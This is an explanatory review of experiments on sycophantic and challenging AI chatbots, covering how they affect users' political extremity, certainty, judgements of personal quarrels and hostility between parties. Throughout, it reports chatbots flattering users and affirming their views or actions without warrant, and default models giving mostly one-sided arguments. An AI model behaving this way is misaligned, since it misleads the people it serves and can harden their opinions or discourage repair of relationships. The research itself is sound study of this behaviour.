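# How AI chatbots that challenge users affect beliefs, polarisation and self-assessment

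## What counts as a challenge, and how are its effects measured?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT are programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. People ask chatbots for advice about money, illness, work and quarrels at home, and argue with them about politics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at a billion.

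AI chatbots tend to affirm users' views and actions whether or not this is warranted, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on human feedback explains part of this tendency (Batista and Griffiths, 2026, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*). Many people worry that constant agreement hardens users' opinions and makes them think too well of themselves, and a common proposal is to build chatbots that challenge users. Experiments have begun to test this proposal, but they differ in what they count as a challenge and what they compare it with, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing those choices.

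Much of the early work on sycophancy dealt with questions that have right answers, where a model might drop a correct answer because the user objected. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) widened the idea to include what they call social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. In their example, a user confesses to having probably done something wrong, and the model replies that they did the right thing. This reply contradicts the user but also flatters them, so a chatbot can disagree with a user and still be sycophantic.

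### How researchers make a chatbot agree or push back

Experimenters usually give every group of participants the same commercial model but change its system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. A sycophantic chatbot is told to validate the participant's view. A challenging chatbot, which some papers call "disagreeable", is told to question that view and offer counterarguments. A neutral chatbot presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A default (or "unprompted") chatbot is the commercial model with no instruction on how to respond to the participant's view.

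A default chatbot is not necessarily a neutral one. Conlon and Schwardmann analysed conversations with their default model and found it 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the participant's existing leaning. Across all their tasks, it gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it.

Making a chatbot neutral therefore takes extra work. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built all their chatbots from the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with identical instructions on tone and formatting. The sycophantic version needed only one system prompt. For the neutral version, the model drafted a reply with no instruction about taking sides, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. The challenging version used the neutral prompt plus a hidden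 exchange, inserted before the conversation, in which a user appears to ask the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

Participants do not always perceive a prompted chatbot as the researchers intended. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, gave chatbots a party identity and had them agree or disagree with participants on a political issue. Only 1,456 of the 1,983 participants passed a check on whether they had perceived the chatbot as intended. Prompts can also change more than one thing at once. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, by Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), people saw conversations from agreeable and challenging chatbots as differing in flattery and validation as well as disagreement. A participant who reacts badly to the challenging chatbot may therefore be reacting to the lack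 of flattery.

The word "challenge" covers several behaviours. If a user thinks their city should cap rents, a chatbot can say that a cap would be a mistake. It can cite opposing facts, such as figures on new building in cities that have tried one. Or it can ask who would pay for repairs and how the cap would apply to a new flat, until the user reaches a part of the plan they cannot explain. Disagreement alone gives the user no evidence except that another view exists. Facts do give evidence, while questions may give none but can still make the user less sure by drawing attention to gaps in their reasoning. If a chatbot does all three in one conversation and the user's opinion changes, researchers cannot tell which one caused the change.

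Few experiments test these behaviours separately. One exception is the third of three experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the researchers divided both the sycophantic and the challenging chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. In other studies, chatbots that challenge users do so in different ways. The one that Ibrahim and colleagues built looks for flaws in reasoning, whereas those in the experiment by Kim and colleagues speak as a Democrat or a Republican who takes the other side. But users may not distinguish between these behaviours as sharply as a designer would. When Rehani and colleagues asked people to rate transcripts, ratings of whether the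 chatbot "disagreed" and whether it "questioned assumptions" were correlated closely enough to form part of a single factor.

### What the outcomes measure

Most of the experiments ask participants to place an opinion on a numerical scale. Suppose 0 means total opposition to a policy, 100 means total support and 50 is the midpoint. Attitude extremity is the distance from that midpoint, whichever side the opinion lies on:

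extremity = |opinion − 50|

A person who moves from 80 to 74 lowers their extremity, or distance from the midpoint of 50, from 30 to 24. Someone who moves from 80 to 20 switches from support to equally strong opposition, so their extremity stays at 30. The measure is useful because a group's average opinion can stay the same while individual opinions change. If half of a group starts at 80 and half at 20, and everyone moves six points toward the midpoint, the average stays at 50 even though everyone has become less extreme.

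Kim and colleagues use a slightly different formula for what they call attitude polarisation. For people who start above 50, they subtract the earlier rating from the later one, and for people who start below 50, they do the reverse. A move from 80 to 74 scores −6, as it does with plain distance. A move from 80 to 20 scores −60, so switching to the opposite side counts as a large moderation. The two formulas give different scores only for people who cross the midpoint, but readers comparing studies should know which one each study uses.

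Conlon and Schwardmann needed a different measure because many of their 30 tasks, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger, have no natural midpoint. They first asked participants which way they were leaning, then measured the gap between the average final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. For example, if those averages were 70 and 40 without a chat and 66 and 44 with one, the chat would have made choices converge by narrowing the gap from 30 to 22.

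These numbers don't measure whether an opinion has improved. For example, someone who rates their agreement that smoking causes cancer at 98 out of 100 has no reason to move towards 50.

Attitude certainty is a separate rating of how sure people say they are. A person may stay at 80 on gun control while their certainty falls from 90 to 70. Someone can also be entirely certain that a middling policy is best. Certainty differs from overconfidence, which is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Researchers can measure overconfidence only on questions with a right answer, so they can't measure it for a general opinion on gun control. Someone who answers ten factual questions, puts their average chance of being correct at 80% and gets six right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

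Researchers do not always follow this usage. Rathje and colleagues use "overconfidence" in their title, but the outcomes in their abstract are extremity, certainty and how favourably people rate themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann measure confidence and accuracy separately in tasks with correct answers. The separation matters because someone who becomes both more confident and more accurate has not necessarily become more overconfident.

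The self-ratings are used to measure the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence or empathy. One person's high rating may be correct, so the bias is visible only across a group, where most people cannot be above the median. An experiment therefore tests whether the group's mean self-rating is higher after one kind of chat than after another. The results can also depend on whom people compare themselves with, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves both with the average person and with specific people in their lives.

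Affective polarisation is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other one. Kim and colleagues measure each on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and subtract the second from the first. A Democrat who gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 30 scores 50. The score falls to 45 if they warm to Republicans by five points or cool towards Democrats by five, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean they feel warmer towards the other party. Perceived issue polarisation is how far apart a person believes the two parties stand. Someone who guesses that the average Democrat would put their agreement with a statement at 75 and the average Republican at 25 scores 50, regardless of their own opinion or the parties' actual views.

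People's views can therefore become less extreme without hostility between groups falling. A voter's score on immigration can move from 80 to 74 while they dislike the other party as much as before. The reverse can also happen. Kim and colleagues found that hostility fell while opinions on the issue did not change.

### Compared with what?

Suppose researchers assign people at random to a sycophantic or a challenging chatbot and then measure extremity. The averages come out at 34 after the sycophantic chat and 28 after the challenging one. Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the chatbots with the six-point difference, but it does not show which chatbot produced it. That depends on where people would have ended up with neither, and a control condition supplies the missing number. With the same two averages, these invented control results would lead to quite different conclusions:

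| Average extremity in the control condition | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot | Effect of the challenging chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | +6 | 0 |
| 34 | 0 | −6 |
| 31 | +3 | −3 |
| 37 | −3 | −9 |

In the top row, the challenging chatbot had no effect and the sycophantic one made people more extreme. In the bottom row, even the sycophantic chatbot made people less extreme, which could happen if it gave them information they lacked. A newspaper could accurately report all of these cases as "people who talked to the challenging chatbot held less extreme views".

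Measuring opinions both before and after the chat helps, but a study still needs a control group. People's opinions may shift simply because they spent ten minutes thinking about a subject or were asked the same question twice, and only a control group can separate those effects from the chatbot's.

Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann object that such a design cannot identify the effect of consulting AI compared with deciding without it. Kim and colleagues also have no group without a political chat. They measure every effect against a chatbot that belongs to the participant's own party and agrees with the participant, arguing that this resembles most political conversation in daily life. That baseline is reasonable for studying what happens when a chatbot stops behaving as expected,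 but it does not show whether the agreeing chatbot itself raised hostility.

Control conditions also differ. Conlon and Schwardmann's control participants had no chat, which suits the question of what AI advice does overall. Rathje and colleagues had theirs talk to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats, which holds constant the experience of chatting with a machine. Kim and colleagues give another reason for every participant to have some kind of conversation. If one group chats and the other only fills in a survey, the difference may reveal the study's purpose, and participants may give the answers they think the researchers want.

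Ibrahim and colleagues had a control group without AI but mainly compared the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. They wanted to isolate the effect of affirmation, and a comparison with a challenging chatbot would have mixed it with the effect of being challenged. Comparing a challenging chatbot with a default one has a similar problem, because the challenging chatbot both flatters users less and opposes them more.

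### What earlier research on people had found

Psychologists were studying how people respond to opposing evidence long before chatbots existed. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, used the term "biased assimilation" to describe how people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value but examine disconfirming evidence critically. They showed 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side thought the study supporting its view was better conducted, and each reported being more convinced of that view after reading both.

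That last finding has held up less well than the first. Participants estimated how much their own views had changed, and there was no comparison group that read something else. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) distinguished people who move from a moderate to an extreme position from people who start neutral and form a view, and concluded that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) found no backlash in three large survey experiments, even under conditions that should favour it in theory. People can evidently think poorly of a piece of evidence and still move a little in its direction.

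The backfire effect is a stronger claim. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) used the term for cases in which unwelcome information leads people to support their original opinion more strongly. They proposed that people who argue against a correction vigorously enough may end up with more supporting arguments in mind than they started with. In their first experiment, students read a mock news article about the Iraq war, and some versions included a correction reporting that Iraq had held no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who saw the correction believed that Iraq had such weapons, against 32% of those who did not. These figures come from only 33 conservatives across both versions. In a modified test a few months later, the correction worked on conservatives as intended.

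Larger studies have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Tom Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 participants and saw no backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), their corrections significantly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Nyhan now agrees, and in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) calls the effect extremely rare in practice. One exception is relevant to how a chatbot should phrase a challenge. *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions and found credible evidence of polarisation, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

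The older research gives better grounds for two other worries. The first is that people often accept a corrected fact without changing their related opinion, for instance by deciding that somebody else is to blame for the fact. The second is that the effects of corrections fade. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), corrections no longer reduced reliance on misinformation after a week, though they did not increase it either. Nyhan gives an example from outside the laboratory, in which belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose immediately after he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011 but returned to its earlier level by 2012.

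## Does disagreement from a chatbot make opinions less extreme or less certain?

Research on corrections suggests that the effect would be modest, since people who read evidence against their view usually shift a little towards the evidence and rarely become more committed to the view. But most of that research used written material that readers could not answer, whereas a chatbot replies to whatever the user says. Rathje and colleagues tested conversations with chatbots in three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. They report that brief chats with sycophantic chatbots made opinions more extreme and more certain, and that challenging chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. They do not name a comparison group for either claim in the abstract, and according to at least one press account, the challenging chatbots reduced neither extremity nor certainty.

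### Three experiments on political opinions

For the first experiment, on gun control, the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 1,083 Americans in all, through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. According to Hedrih, participants rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot, another to a challenging one and a third to the default one, while the control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

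Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control condition. These figures probably come from the first experiment, because Iyer reports them next to a result for a GPT-4 model and the later experiments used newer models. If they are points on a 0–100 opinion scale, someone who would otherwise finish at 80 would finish at about 83 after the sycophantic chat and about 78 after the challenging one.

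A fall of 2.28 points against control contradicts the claim that challenging chatbots lowered neither outcome. A revised preprint is unlikely to explain the contradiction, since *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) still cites the first version. The accounts may instead describe different comparisons. Challenging chatbots could lower extremity across the three experiments combined but not in one of them. They could also leave people less extreme than sycophantic chatbots do, but no less extreme than a chat about pets does.

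The researchers' abstract and the figure comparing participants with the control group agree on extremity, and they should outweigh a press account. The evidence that challenging chatbots reduce certainty is weaker. The abstract reports a fall in certainty but not its size, and Iyer gives a figure for certainty only after the sycophantic chat.

The fall in extremity is also small enough that its statistical significance could depend on details of the analysis. Neither the abstract nor Iyer gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data), but it can be roughly estimated by assuming four equal groups of about 271 people. If people's changes in extremity had a standard deviation (a measure of how much they varied) of 10 points, the interval around −2.28 would run from about −4.0 to −0.6. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the interval would be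 about −4.8 to +0.2, which includes zero, so the researchers could not rule out that the challenging chatbot had no effect.

The second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. It helps check whether the first result was specific to gun control or to one model. It is less suited to comparing topics, because an even split across four groups and three topics would leave about 85 people in each combination. That is too few to tell whether, for example, being challenged changes people's opinions on abortion less than their opinions on healthcare.

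Rathje and colleagues had expected the default chatbot to make people more extreme too, but Iyer reports that default GPT-4o produced no significant rise in extremity. A default chatbot could conceivably make someone less extreme even if it raises more arguments for their side than against it, because people often know their own side's arguments already. Someone who hears eight arguments for their leaning and five against it may already know most of the eight but few of the five.

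### Why facts matter more than validation

A sycophantic chatbot usually both praises users' views and supplies facts that support them. The third experiment separated the two by testing sycophantic and challenging chatbots with and without facts. It involved 1,183 people and three models: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. With someone who supports gun control, for example, a sycophantic chatbot with facts might cite research linking gun laws to fewer deaths, while one without facts could only call the person's view thoughtful and understandable.

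When both chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the challenging one. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when neither chatbot supplied facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that presenting facts one-sidedly drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

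This result makes the political effect look a lot like ordinary persuasion, in which people hear a selection of evidence and move in the direction it points. Checking each of a chatbot's statements for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a chatbot could make someone more extreme with only true statements if it left out others that pointed the other way. The result also suggests that telling a chatbot merely to disagree will do little to make opinions less extreme.

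The experiment does not rule out an effect of validation, however. Finding a difference between one pair of chatbots but not the other does not establish that the two gaps differ in size, which would require testing one gap against the other. Small gaps would also have been hard to detect. If the researchers split participants evenly among the four chatbots and a control group, each group had about 237 people. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.6 points, so it could easily have missed a one-point gap between the chatbots without facts. Both comparisons were also between a sycophantic chatbot and a challenging one, so they do not show whether supporting facts hardened opinions, opposing facts softened them, or both.

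Other experiments also suggest that information matters. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes an experiment with 811 people on American support for Ukraine. A chatbot designed to reduce polarisation moved participants to more moderate positions than a chatbot that confirmed their existing views. It worked particularly well on those who said they had learned something new. A second experiment, with 838 people, compared three ways of changing views on immigration policy: a chatbot, a fixed text, and human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. All three brought people closer to moderate positions, and the chatbot did about as well as the other two. Because the fixed text worked about as well as the chatbot, much of the effect probably comes from what people read rather than from the exchange.

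PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes a study that compared chatbots with human persuaders and a placebo. The persuaders argued for set positions, such as that transgender people should be able to use the restroom matching their gender identity and that the federal minimum wage should stay at $7.25 an hour. Both chatbots and humans changed opinions more than the placebo did, and neither did better than the other, immediately or five weeks later. This shows that chatbots can change policy opinions, but it does not necessarily make them more moderate, because a participant who already opposed a higher minimum wage would have become more extreme by agreeing with the persuader.

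### Arguing back

People who meet an opposing view may argue against it, and Nyhan and Reifler proposed that this is how a correction could backfire. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes several experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Those who thought they were talking to a person disagreed more openly, used "but" and "however" more often, and gave more reasons for their own position.

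Tomaino explains the difference by what people expect to achieve by arguing. Changing another person's mind is satisfying, but people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so arguing with it seems pointless. By not arguing, they also avoid rehearsing the reasons for their original opinion. Further experiments support this account. Participants argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage over a human, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or when they had the goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a message that they could not answer, the AI had no advantage over a human.

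People might therefore argue more with a challenging chatbot that readily concedes points than with one that seems immovable, but these experiments compared an apparent AI with an apparent human, not two styles of chatbot. They also don't show how much people would have changed their minds without a conversation.

People may also judge the same argument differently when an AI makes it. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* reports four studies, with 2,061 participants in total, in which people saw opposing messages from AI as less biased, more informative and less intended to persuade than those from humans. Participants were also more receptive to the AI messages, but the evidence that this changed their attitudes is preliminary. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw challenging chatbots as highly biased, but their participants were comparing chatbots with each other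 rather than with humans, so both findings can be true.

### Judgements about personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved well in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how people judge their own behaviour in such conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose disputes in which readers had ruled against the writer but GPT-4o had affirmed the writer's actions. Without knowing the readers' verdict, participants read one reply that either affirmed their actions or sided with the forum's readers.

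In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, as in the other two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups in all three experiments, with 95% confidence intervals.

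| Experiment | Belief in being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

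The letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute followed the same pattern as their ratings. In the non-sycophantic group, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group.

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. Someone who lived through a quarrel knows far more about it than a stranger who reads a short description, and may have settled on an opinion long ago, so a chatbot's verdict should influence them less. The live chat is therefore the better guide to what happens outside a laboratory.

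Neither the warmth of the reply nor its label as human or AI significantly changed the effect on these judgements. In Tomaino's experiments, people responded differently to an apparent AI, but the AI lost its advantage when they read only one reply and could not answer it. Participants in the labelling experiment were in the same situation, so the two results may be consistent.

The larger difficulty with these experiments is that they compare an affirming chatbot with a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues call the second chatbot "non-sycophantic", but define it as one that disapproved of the user's actions, which makes it closer to a challenging chatbot than to a neutral one. In the live chat, users' belief that they were in the right averaged about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after disapproval, as calculated from the published differences and percentages. The experiment did not include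 a group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of that gap came from affirmation and how much from disapproval.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, since people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This may be because someone who confesses to a quarrel and hears no criticism assumes that they did nothing wrong. Comparison with a group that consulted no chatbot would have avoided this problem and tested their suggestion that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice.

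Even with such a group, it would be hard to tell whether a fall in people's belief that they were right was an improvement. The forum's verdict provides a rough standard for the imagined disputes, and disapproval moved people closer to it. But in the live chat, the chatbot heard only one side of a real quarrel, and some participants may well have been right.

These results probably apply more to ordinary chatbots than those of the political experiments do. The sycophantic chatbot in the live chat affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do, whereas on gun control the default chatbot did not make people significantly more extreme. Users may also find sycophancy harder to notice in personal advice. In Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the affirming and disapproving chatbots as equally objective.

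### How large are the effects, and is agreement stronger?

If an experiment found that agreement from a chatbot made people significantly more certain of their opinions, but disagreement did not make them significantly less certain, one could conclude that people readily accept support and dismiss criticism.

But an experiment can easily miss a small fall in certainty. With 480 participants in two equal groups and one rating from each person, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Finding no significant fall would therefore be weak evidence that disagreement has no effect on certainty.

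The figures from Rathje and colleagues show little sign that agreement affects extremity more than disagreement does. Agreement raised extremity by 2.68 points and disagreement lowered it by 2.28, a difference in size of 0.4. With groups of 271 and a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% interval for that difference would run from about −2.5 to +3.3, so the two effects could be equal, or either could be more than twice the other. The scale also limits how far agreement can push people. A person who starts at 95 out of 100 can become only five points more extreme, but has plenty of room to become less so. Agreement might therefore have a stronger effect than the averages show, especially among committed partisans.

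Current evidence suggests that agreement and disagreement from a chatbot change how extreme people's political opinions are by roughly similar amounts. Certainty may be different. There is better evidence that it rises after agreement than that it falls after disagreement, though no one has shown that the two changes differ in size.

The political effects are small in practical terms. The two figures for extremity add up to a gap of about 5 points on a 100-point scale between the sycophantic and challenging chatbots. In the live chats about personal conflicts, the gap in people's belief that they were right was about one point on a scale spanning six points, or 17% of its length. The comparison is loose because these are different kinds of judgement, but a single conversation seems to influence how people see a particular quarrel more than how they see gun control.

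A fall of 2.28 points would turn a supporter of gun control into an opponent only if that person was already close to the midpoint. Effects this small can also fail to appear under another design, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, chatbots that disagreed with people did not change their opinions on the issue. Some people may have changed much more than the average, however. The same average could result from everyone moving by about two points, or from one person in ten moving by 23 points and the rest not moving at all. The second pattern would matter more in politics, because some of the people who moved that far might change how they vote.

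Rathje and colleagues measured opinions straight after one short chat, but many people talk to chatbots every day. Repeated conversations could add to the effect if each one brought new facts, but they could add very little if the chatbot kept repeating the same few arguments or if people returned to their old opinions between chats.

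## Can a chatbot that challenges partisans reduce hostility between political camps?

Kim and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could make people less hostile to the other party. They started from the idea that many political conversations teach people nothing new about the parties. A Democrat who hears a Republican disagree with them learns only what they already assumed about Republicans. But if the Republican agrees, or a fellow Democrat disagrees, the opinion isn't the one they expected from that party, and they have a reason to reconsider their view of one of the parties. The researchers call this expectation violation.

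Researchers find it hard to separate the effect of a speaker's party from the effect of disagreement when the speakers are human, because people from the other party usually disagree. With a chatbot, they can combine any party with any opinion.

### Four chatbots for one opinion

In September 2025, the researchers recruited 1,983 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each participant chose a political issue that mattered to them and explained their position in a few sentences, which a language model condensed into a single statement. Participants rated how much they agreed with the statement, and how much they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree with it, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot.

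For example, a participant who is a Democrat and opposes US tariffs is randomly assigned to talk to one of four chatbots: a Democrat that opposes the tariffs, a Democrat that defends them, a Republican that opposes them or a Republican that defends them. Each chatbot states its party and position in its first message.

Before the chat, participants rated their own party at 74 out of 100 for warmth and the other party at 27, so affective polarisation averaged about 47. On average, they thought the two parties stood about 50 points apart on their statement. The table shows how each group differed after the chat from people who talked to the own-party chatbot that agreed with them.

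| Chatbot | Affective polarisation | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Perceived issue polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −2.3 | +0.9 (not significant) | −4.6 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −1.0 | +4.3 | −9.6 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.3 | no significant change |

The two chatbots that broke expectations narrowed the gap in feelings in different ways. The participant in the example would mostly feel cooler towards Democrats after hearing a fellow Democrat defend tariffs, and mostly warmer towards Republicans after hearing a Republican oppose them. Disagreement from their own party also led participants to place its position 5.4 points further from theirs, while agreement from the other party led them to place its position 11.3 points closer. Participants' own positions on the issue did not measurably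 change.

The chatbot that reduced hostility most agreed with the participant's opinion, as a sycophantic chatbot would, and challenged only their picture of the other party. This agreement from the other party lowered affective polarisation by 6.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans. Disagreement from a participant's own party, which is closer to what people usually mean by a challenging chatbot, had a less consistent effect. It lowered polarisation by 5.1 points among Democrats but by only 1.0 among Republicans, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

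Perceived issue polarisation may have fallen without participants becoming better informed. The agreeing other-party chatbot claimed to speak for many members of its party, and it would have made the same claim about almost any opinion. If the parties are in fact far apart on an issue, someone who comes away thinking they are close is less well informed than before. To tell whether the conversations corrected participants' views of the parties, the researchers would have had to compare participants' guesses with what Democrats and Republicans actually think.

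### Is it a gain to feel cooler towards one's own party?

When the other party agreed with people, about four-fifths of the effect on affective polarisation came from people feeling warmer towards that party. When their own party disagreed with them, most of the effect came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, and any warming towards the other party was too small to detect.

Feeling somewhat less warmly toward one's own party could be useful. Kim and colleagues note that people often overestimate how united their party is. A Democrat who learns that other Democrats disagree about tariffs may find it easier to disagree with the party, or to tolerate members who do.

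But people worry about affective polarisation mainly because of how partisans treat their opponents, for example by refusing to work with them or believe anything they say. Liking one's own party slightly less does not obviously change that, and could just as well make a person more cynical about politics in general. The own-party chatbot that disagreed with participants did not measurably reduce hostility between the camps in the ordinary sense of the word. Neither chatbot that broke expectations changed support for political violence or for undemocratic acts by the participant's own party, although few participants supported these to begin with.

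Warmer feelings towards opponents are not always desirable. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that polarisation can rise because a marginalised group is demanding equal rights. They do not consider reducing polarisation a worthwhile goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise opposed to a democratic constitution.

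### What the missing control group could have shown

The experiment had no group that chatted about something other than politics, so it cannot show whether the disagreeing own-party chatbot narrowed the gap in feelings or the agreeing one widened it. Such a group would also have helped to separate expectation violation from a simpler explanation, that people like a party more when someone who speaks for it agrees with them and less when that person disagrees. Both explanations predict that agreement from the other party will warm people to it and that disagreement from their own party will cool them towards it. They differ on agreement from a person's own party. Expectation violation predicts little effect, because people expect that agreement, while the simpler explanation predicts that they will become fonder of their party.

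The disagreeing other-party chatbot is also hard for the theory to explain, because it broke no expectation but narrowed the gap in feelings by about as much as the disagreeing own-party chatbot did. However, in a robustness check that kept only the participants who had recognised whether their chatbot agreed with them, the effect shrank from 3.0 points to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the effect partly reflects their instruction to keep the conversation civil.

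However, the groups in this check may not be comparable, because it keeps only people who recognised whether their chatbot mostly agreed or disagreed with them. That was 97% of those who talked to the agreeing own-party chatbot, but only 54% of those who talked to the disagreeing one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller estimate is also about −3.7 to +0.1, so the disagreeing other-party chatbot may still have had a modest effect.

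The researchers also told the disagreeing chatbots that people underestimate how much they have in common with the other party, and instructed them to correct this misperception. They did not give the agreeing chatbots this instruction. Some of the effect of disagreement could therefore come from the chatbots arguing directly that the parties have more in common than people think. This cannot explain the effects of the agreeing other-party chatbot, which were the largest.

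*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) did include non-political control groups. In one of its experiments, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that represented a typical Republican, debating cats and dogs with another chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. The researchers asked the first group to find out how Republicans think about environmental policy. Afterwards, that group rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, while both control groups rated them at 17.

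This chatbot was not told to agree or disagree with participants. It seems to have made them warmer toward Republicans by correcting their beliefs about them. In another of the studies, Democrats badly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying green products. On a scale from 1 to 5, Republicans averaged 3.7 and the Republican chatbot only 3.1, but Democrats' guesses were lower still. The chatbot therefore brought Democrats closer to the truth even though it exaggerated Republicans' views. People whose guesses became more accurate also tended to warm more, which fits expectation violation, although the researchers did not vary accuracy directly.

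Some of the 12-point difference may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find and answering accordingly, which would be easier for people who had just spent ten minutes learning about Republicans. Kim and colleagues' design is less open to this problem because all their participants discussed politics with a partisan chatbot.

### The tone of the disagreement

Hruschka and Appel tested disagreement more directly, in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Their chatbots had no party affiliation and argued against the participant's most extreme opinion on one of four issues, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version argued firmly and directly. Another made the same kind of case but hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's view and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

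Both versions made opinions less extreme than a control chat about firefighters did, by about the same amount. But the chatbot that listened and asked questions also made participants feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them about the issue, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control chat and 0.55 compared with the blunt chatbot. The blunt chatbot therefore appears to have left people colder towards their opponents than the control chat did.

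Politeness alone may not make people feel warmer towards the other camp. The first experiment included a third version of the chatbot that hedged and acknowledged the participant's view but did not ask the extra questions. People who talked to it felt warmer than those who talked to the blunt chatbot, but no warmer than those in the control chat. These results may help explain why Kim and colleagues, who told all their chatbots to stay respectful, saw no sign that disagreement from the other party increased hostility.

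*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in the UK and the US, found that people became more open to other views when counterarguments were respectful and when they relied on evidence rather than emotion. Whether the argument came from the reader's own party or the other one made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that disagreement is especially effective when it comes from one's own side, although openness to other views is not the same as warmth towards the people who hold them.

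### Does it help that the speaker is an AI?

People might resent an opposing argument less if they think a machine produced it. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) is a conference version of the research in *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*. In each of four experiments, participants who disagreed with a given message all read the same text, but the researchers told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human source.

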